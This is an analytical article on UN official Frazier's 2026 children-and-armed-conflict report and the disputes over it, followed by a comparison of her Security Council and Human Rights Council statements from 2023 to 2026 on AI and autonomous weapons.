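Government forces were the main perpetrators for the first time, with 15,881 violations to non-state groups' 15,616, according to Security Council Report. Guterres wrote that government forces were responsible for a majority, but that is true only if the count excludes the roughly 7,000 cases that the UN did not attribute to either side. Their share of all verified violations was about 41 per cent. Their narrow lead could grow, since the UN says that Israeli explosive weapons caused most of the Gaza killings it has yet to attribute.

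Press accounts differ on Israel's share of the violations. The UN attributed 9,465 violations in Israel and the Occupied Palestinian Territory to Israeli forces, about 25 per cent of the world total, while Security Council Report puts Israel's share at "almost 30 percent". The full share is somewhat above 25 per cent because the UN also attributed violations in Lebanon, Syria and Yemen to Israeli forces and counted them under those countries. The share would exceed 30 per cent if the UN attributed all 2,518 pending cases to Israel.

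About 60 per cent of the 9,465 violations were denials of humanitarian access, which cannot lead to listing. The UN lists Israeli forces for killing and maiming children and for attacking schools and hospitals. It also lists the armed wing of Hamas, to which it attributed only one verified violation in 2025, so a lower count does not by itself remove a party from the list.

Frazier presented the report at the Security Council's annual debate on 24 June 2026 (Russell, 2026, *UNICEF Executive Catherine Russell's remarks at the United Nations Security Council*). Nearly 100 speakers took part. In *Security Council Open Debate on Children and Armed Conflict*, Frazier called the report "an indictment of inaction" and asked members to press the nine listed state forces to change how they fight. She also raised the use of artificial intelligence in war and asked that departing peace operations hand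 over child protection, as Malta's resolution 2764 requires. She told Arab News that she had images of children in her mind as she read out the numbers (*UN child rights chief slams ‘increased impunity toward international law’*, 2026).

### Objections to Frazier and to the list

Israel's dispute with the office began before Frazier's appointment. JNS reports that Israel cut ties in June 2024 over the UN's decision to list its forces alongside groups such as ISIS and Boko Haram. When Guterres chose Frazier, Wagenheim wrote that Israeli officials had largely seen Gamba as meticulous and ready to point out flaws in her mandate that could skew the data. He contrasted this with Frazier's record on Gaza, including her remark that it was "way too early to tell" whether Hamas could become a peaceful party, but quoted no Israeli official on Frazier. The UN's notice had cited her work with the elected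 Council members as a qualification for the post.

In January 2026, a memorandum in the Federal Register (2026) listed Frazier's office among the UN bodies from which the United States would withdraw. Days later, Israel's foreign ministry announced that it was cutting ties with several more UN bodies and repeated that it had already severed ties with Frazier's office, according to Daily Alert's *Israel Severs Ties with More UN Agencies* (2026).

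Frazier clashed with Israel's ambassador, Danny Danon, on 19 June at a UN meeting on sexual violence in war. Danon demanded the resignation of Pramila Patten, the UN official whose separate report had just listed Israel for sexual violence. Frazier shouted a point of order, told him to stop making "personal attacks" and said that she had "verified evidence". Danon replied that Israel was a member state, that she worked for the UN and that she should be quiet (The Straits Times, *Israeli envoy and UN official clash at hearing on children in conflict*, 2026). He later complained in a letter to the Security Council.

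At the debate five days later, Israel's representative held up social media posts and accused Frazier of engaging with antisemites. The UN summary does not include the posts' contents. He also argued that the UN's standards for counting attacks on schools and hospitals rarely faced scrutiny, and asked the Council to test the evidence and its sources. The report gives totals rather than case files, so outsiders cannot use it to check individual attributions. But the UN had not assigned blame for 94 per cent of the Gaza killings it verified, which suggests that its staff do not automatically attribute cases to Israel.

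The United States objected on legal grounds. The UN had attributed 57 child casualties in Yemen to air strikes it had authorised against the Houthis. Its representative said that deliberate killing by armed groups was a grave violation, but that "the incidental killing of civilians by State armed forces is not". The law of war does not prohibit every civilian death, and the UN's casualty figures include children hit in crossfire or by old explosives, without ruling on whether each attack was lawful. Frazier told the Council that "these are not tragic accidents of war", and held that the harm from air strikes and shelling in crowded areas was foreseeable and avoidable.

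Russia, whose forces were listed for the fourth year running, said that the allegations about deported Ukrainian children were lies and that the UN ignored Russian children killed by Ukraine. Guterres had expressed concern about how Ukrainian operations inside Russia affected children, though he gave no separate figure for them. Iran complained that the report did not adequately reflect the war of June 2025, in which it said Israel had killed 47 Iranian children.

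### Developments since June 2026

On 19 October the Security Council adopted resolution 2832, on the effects of digital technologies on children in armed conflict. iefimerida's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that Greece presented the text, all fifteen members voted for it and more than 90 states co-sponsored it. The resolution urges states to protect children from violations linked to these technologies, according to Abdulhameed's *UN Security Council adopts resolution to protect children from digital risks* (2026). Frazier welcomed the resolution.

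A week later the Council met to mark thirty years of the mandate, and Frazier addressed it again. The British ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, said that drones had caused almost 80 per cent of the reported child casualties in Sudan in the first four months of 2026. She urged members to protect the monitoring system.

By June 2026, Security Council members had still not agreed on who should chair their committees that year, and the working group Frazier once chaired had been inactive. She could still negotiate with governments and armed groups, but without the group's conclusions to support her.

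Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. The post of Special Representative does not end with his term, because the General Assembly created it, but the Secretary-General chooses who holds it. The notice of Frazier's appointment gives no fixed term, so the next Secretary-General could keep her or name someone else.

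## Statements on artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2026

As Malta's Permanent Representative, Frazier set out her government's policy on artificial intelligence in two speeches to the UN Security Council, in July 2023 and December 2024. Both were entirely about AI. She spoke about it again at the UN in 2026 as Special Representative for Children and Armed Conflict, in one sentence of a March speech and seven sentences of a June speech.

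### July 2023: the call for a ban

The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, under the British presidency. Two outside experts spoke: Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to the verbatim record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), Clark compared AI development to building engines without understanding combustion. He said that governments had no agreed standards for testing the most advanced systems, so they depended on what the companies knew.

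Frazier began with peaceful uses of AI, such as drones that deliver aid or help peacekeepers monitor an area, then turned to cyberattacks, disinformation, autonomous weapons and discriminatory algorithms. Her main argument was that, because governments and others were racing to be first in AI, "governance and control practices must be developed at a comparable pace". She wanted the Council to push for strong governance and to play "an important anticipatory role" by watching developments closely and dealing with threats in good time.

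Some members wanted a smaller role for the Council. Brazil's representative thought it premature to treat AI mainly as a security question and preferred to discuss it in the General Assembly, where every state has a seat. Ghana also wanted the wider membership to lead. Malta's position partly overlapped with theirs, since Frazier also backed a working group on digital security open to all member states.

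She offered Malta's policy as a model. Since 2019 the government had been developing an ethical framework for AI in line with EU guidelines. Its principles were to put people first, respect existing law and human rights, weigh benefits against risks, and follow emerging international standards. Malta was also helping to negotiate the EU's AI Act, though the Act as later adopted exempts systems used only for military purposes, including weapons.

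Frazier argued that machines "cannot make human-like decisions" involving distinction, proportionality and precaution, three principles of the laws of war. Her argument concerned lethal autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention.

Suppose an armed drone finds a lorry parked beside a school. Distinction permits attacks only on fighters and military objects, so someone has to establish whether the lorry is carrying ammunition or food. Even if it is carrying ammunition, proportionality forbids the strike if the expected harm to pupils and other civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to do everything feasible to spare civilians, which could include checking the target again, choosing a smaller weapon or waiting until the lorry drives away. The attacker must also call off the strike if the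 harm to civilians now looks excessive.

Software may be able to recognise the lorry. Judging proportionality is harder to automate, because children's lives and a load of ammunition have no common unit, and the value of destroying the load depends on the course of the battle. The United Arab Emirates was more optimistic and told the Council that AI could help keep responses in conflicts proportionate. Both views can be right if software supplies the information and a person makes the decision.

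Malta's objection rests on what machines cannot do, so it could weaken as they improve. Brazil gave a reason that does not depend on machines' abilities. It quoted a principle states approved in 2019, which says that people must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

The scope of Malta's proposed ban was less clear than the reason for it. Frazier said that autonomous weapons "currently exploiting AI should be banned" and that only weapons that fully comply with humanitarian and human rights law should be regulated. She presumably meant that states could keep lawful weapons, subject to rules. Taken literally, though, the ban would cover every lethal autonomous weapon that uses AI, however it is used.

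Guterres and Ecuador were more precise about which weapons to prohibit. Guterres wanted to prohibit weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. Ecuador wanted a prohibition wherever states could not ensure sufficient human control and respect for the three principles. Malta may have had much the same weapons in mind, but Frazier did not say how to tell a lawful system from an unlawful one.

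### Existential risk and alignment

Several speakers at the July meeting raised existential risks from AI as well as weapons and disinformation. Guterres recalled that the creators of generative AI had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". Yi Zeng said AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term, and that nobody had yet given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect people. Mozambique proposed negotiating a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged.

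Ecuador's representative, Pérez Loose, raised the question of how to make sure that AI's discoveries serve people and do not destroy them, which AI researchers call the problem of alignment. He compared it with the questions that Einstein, Oppenheimer and Von Neumann had faced.

Frazier's speech did not mention existential risk or alignment. It also did not mention AI and nuclear weapons, although Guterres, Brazil and Ecuador all did. She came closest when she warned that the misuse or "unintended consequences" of AI could threaten peace, but her examples were of malicious use and discrimination. Most governments at the meeting also left out existential risk, so the omission is weak evidence of Malta's position and even weaker evidence of how seriously Frazier herself takes the danger.

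### The Geneva talks and the December 2024 statement

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts certain weapons, such as blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts does the detailed work and decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text. The principle that Brazil quoted came out of these talks and is not legally binding.

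Governments were far apart in the July 2023 debate. Ecuador said that ethical principles were not enough and wanted a binding international framework. Switzerland supported work on both prohibitions and restrictions. The United States promoted a voluntary political declaration under which military AI would remain accountable to a human chain of command. China wanted to ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur" but did not call for a treaty in its speech. Guterres asked governments to conclude a binding agreement by 2026. Later in 2023 the convention's members told the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument, but left open whether it would be binding.

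The Security Council met on AI on 19 December 2024, less than two weeks before Malta's term ended. In *Security Council briefing on Artificial Intelligence*, Frazier (2024) devoted most of Malta's statement to ethics and development. She said that national laws should require fairness, transparency, accountability and gender equality, and that human oversight should prevent automated decisions from eroding people's rights. She called for more women in technology and its governance, and for training and technology transfer for developing countries so that they could benefit from AI and help write the rules.

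She addressed weapons in a single sentence, saying it would be "relevant" for the international community to reach consensus in the Geneva group "so as to have adequate regulation on autonomous weapons". She did not repeat the call for a ban or mention distinction, proportionality or precaution.

This was a weaker demand than in 2023, but it does not prove that Malta had given up on the ban. Regulation can include prohibitions, and a government that wants consensus has a reason not to insist publicly on what it prefers. "Adequate regulation" also suited a negotiation whose members had not yet agreed on what kind of instrument they were writing. But almost any government could accept the phrase, including one that opposed a ban.

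In other respects Malta said more about military AI than it had in 2023. Frazier proposed independent oversight to ensure that military uses met legal and ethical standards, and asked governments to consider gender equality in military AI to protect women and girls in conflict zones. She did not suggest who would carry out the oversight or how they would get access to secret military systems. She also called for cooperation on best practices for testing AI. Clark had told the Council in 2023 that such practices did not yet exist.

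In 2023 Frazier had said that the Security Council must push for strong governance, but in 2024 Malta's argument no longer included a role for the Council. She instead assigned the work to member states, companies and civil society, and to UN initiatives such as the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. This time she used the word "alignment", but only to say that transparency and accountability would keep AI in line with society's values, not to refer to the technical problem that Ecuador had described.

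### Speaking for children in 2026

By March 2026 Frazier no longer spoke for a government. In her *Statement to the Human Rights Council*, Frazier (2026) said that "emerging technologies, including autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence" had further heightened children's exposure to harm. She mentioned them alongside fighting in cities and attacks on schools and hospitals, but gave no example of an autonomous weapon injuring a child. She pointed to an existing political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas rather than asking for human control or new rules. That declaration deals with where armed forces use such weapons, not with who or what selects the target.

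At the Security Council's debate on 24 June, Frazier said that the growing use of unmanned systems and AI was changing how wars are fought. Without "meaningful human oversight", she said, these technologies could increase the harm to children and distance decision-makers from the human consequences of war. She asked for "meaningful human control, transparency, and accountability", and said that advanced weapons do not reduce anyone's obligations under international law.

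She spoke of both oversight and control without explaining how they differ. A person can oversee a system by watching it and having the power to intervene, while control requires enough information, time and authority to decide whether an attack should go ahead. An officer who has a few seconds to approve each target on a screen might meet a weak definition of oversight but have little control. Yi Zeng had made a related point in 2023, when he told the Council that human control had to be effective and that AI must not overload the people working with it.

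Frazier's request also covered more than autonomous weapons. If software recommends a target and an officer approves the strike, the weapon is not autonomous in the usual sense, so a ban like the one Malta proposed in 2023 might not apply. A demand for meaningful human control would still apply, but it is less strict than a ban because an army can promise human control and define it for itself.

In the same speech, Frazier acknowledged that technology can also spare civilians. She cited an unnamed world leader's remark that armed forces do not always need to destroy a whole building to hit a specific target. She said that modern capabilities increasingly allowed greater precision, and that what mattered was "what choices are made".

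The evidence of harm is much stronger for drones than for AI. Drones caused most of the reported child casualties in Sudan in early 2026, according to the British statement in Newsroom America. But a person often steers a drone and chooses its target remotely, so these casualties are not evidence of harm from autonomous weapons. The UN's six grave violations are defined by what happened to a child, not by how an attacker chose the target. A monitor may be able to identify a drone from its wreckage, but will usually need information from the armed forces to know whether software selected the target.

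According to a headline on her office's website, Frazier welcomed a new Security Council resolution on the impact of digital technologies. This is resolution 2832, which Greece proposed and the Council adopted in October. Greece used its month in the presidency to raise the issue of children in war, as Malta had in 2023 and 2024.

The resolution is mainly about children's lives online. According to Abdulhameed's summary, it urges parties to conflicts to stop recruiting children through social media and other digital platforms. It asks governments to provide safe ways to report abuse and to help survivors, and encourages investment in remote learning and digital skills, including for children who have left armed groups. Abdulhameed mentions AI only in connection with a separate appeal in January, when UNICEF and other UN bodies asked technology companies to respect children's rights.

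Frazier had raised online recruitment with the Ukrainian government in April, so the resolution supported work she was already doing. She welcomed the resolution, but that is not evidence of her position on autonomous weapons.

### What changed between the speeches

| Date and audience | Speaking for | On weapons | On human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023, Security Council | Malta | Ban autonomous weapons that use AI, regulate lawful ones | Machines cannot make the legal judgements |
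| 19 December 2024, Security Council | Malta | Consensus in Geneva and "adequate regulation" | Human oversight of AI in general |
| March 2026, Human Rights Council | UN office for children and armed conflict | Autonomous weapons put children at greater risk | No request |
| 24 June 2026, Security Council | UN office for children and armed conflict | Existing law applies to advanced systems | Meaningful human control and oversight |

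Three of the four speeches address human judgement and accountability. Frazier's warning in June 2026 that "technology must not outpace responsibility" resembles Malta's argument in 2023 that governance should keep up with the race to develop AI.

The proposed remedy changed more. In 2023 Malta wanted a new prohibition, and in 2024 it wanted the Geneva talks to produce regulation. In June 2026 Frazier asked governments to obey existing law. Speaking about harm to children in general, she said that "the rules exist" and that political will was missing. None of the six recommendations near the end of her speech mentioned AI. Her new job explains much of this, because she now negotiates with armies and armed groups over how they treat children, while governments negotiate weapons treaties among themselves.

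The two Maltese speeches are good evidence of Malta's policy but not of Frazier's private opinions. She had told The Malta Independent that specialists in the mission worked on its texts, and she was bound by instructions whether or not she agreed with them. The 2024 statement contains the same sentence about human judgement twice, probably through an editing error. A difference in wording does not necessarily mean that she changed her mind.

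Her UN speeches are somewhat better evidence of her own views, since she chose to raise AI in debates about children and no longer needed the Maltese government's approval. But she was still speaking for an office under the Secretary-General, in language that many governments use. Brazil, for example, told the Council in 2023 that it was guided by "meaningful human control", three years before Frazier asked for it there.

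Guterres continued to oppose autonomous weapons in stronger terms. He had set 2026 as the target year for a treaty, and on 24 November 2026 he told a Council meeting on AI and drones that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). In June, Frazier could have repeated his call for a ban without contradicting the UN's position. But she had only a few sentences for AI in a long speech about children, so leaving out the call does not show that she opposes a ban.
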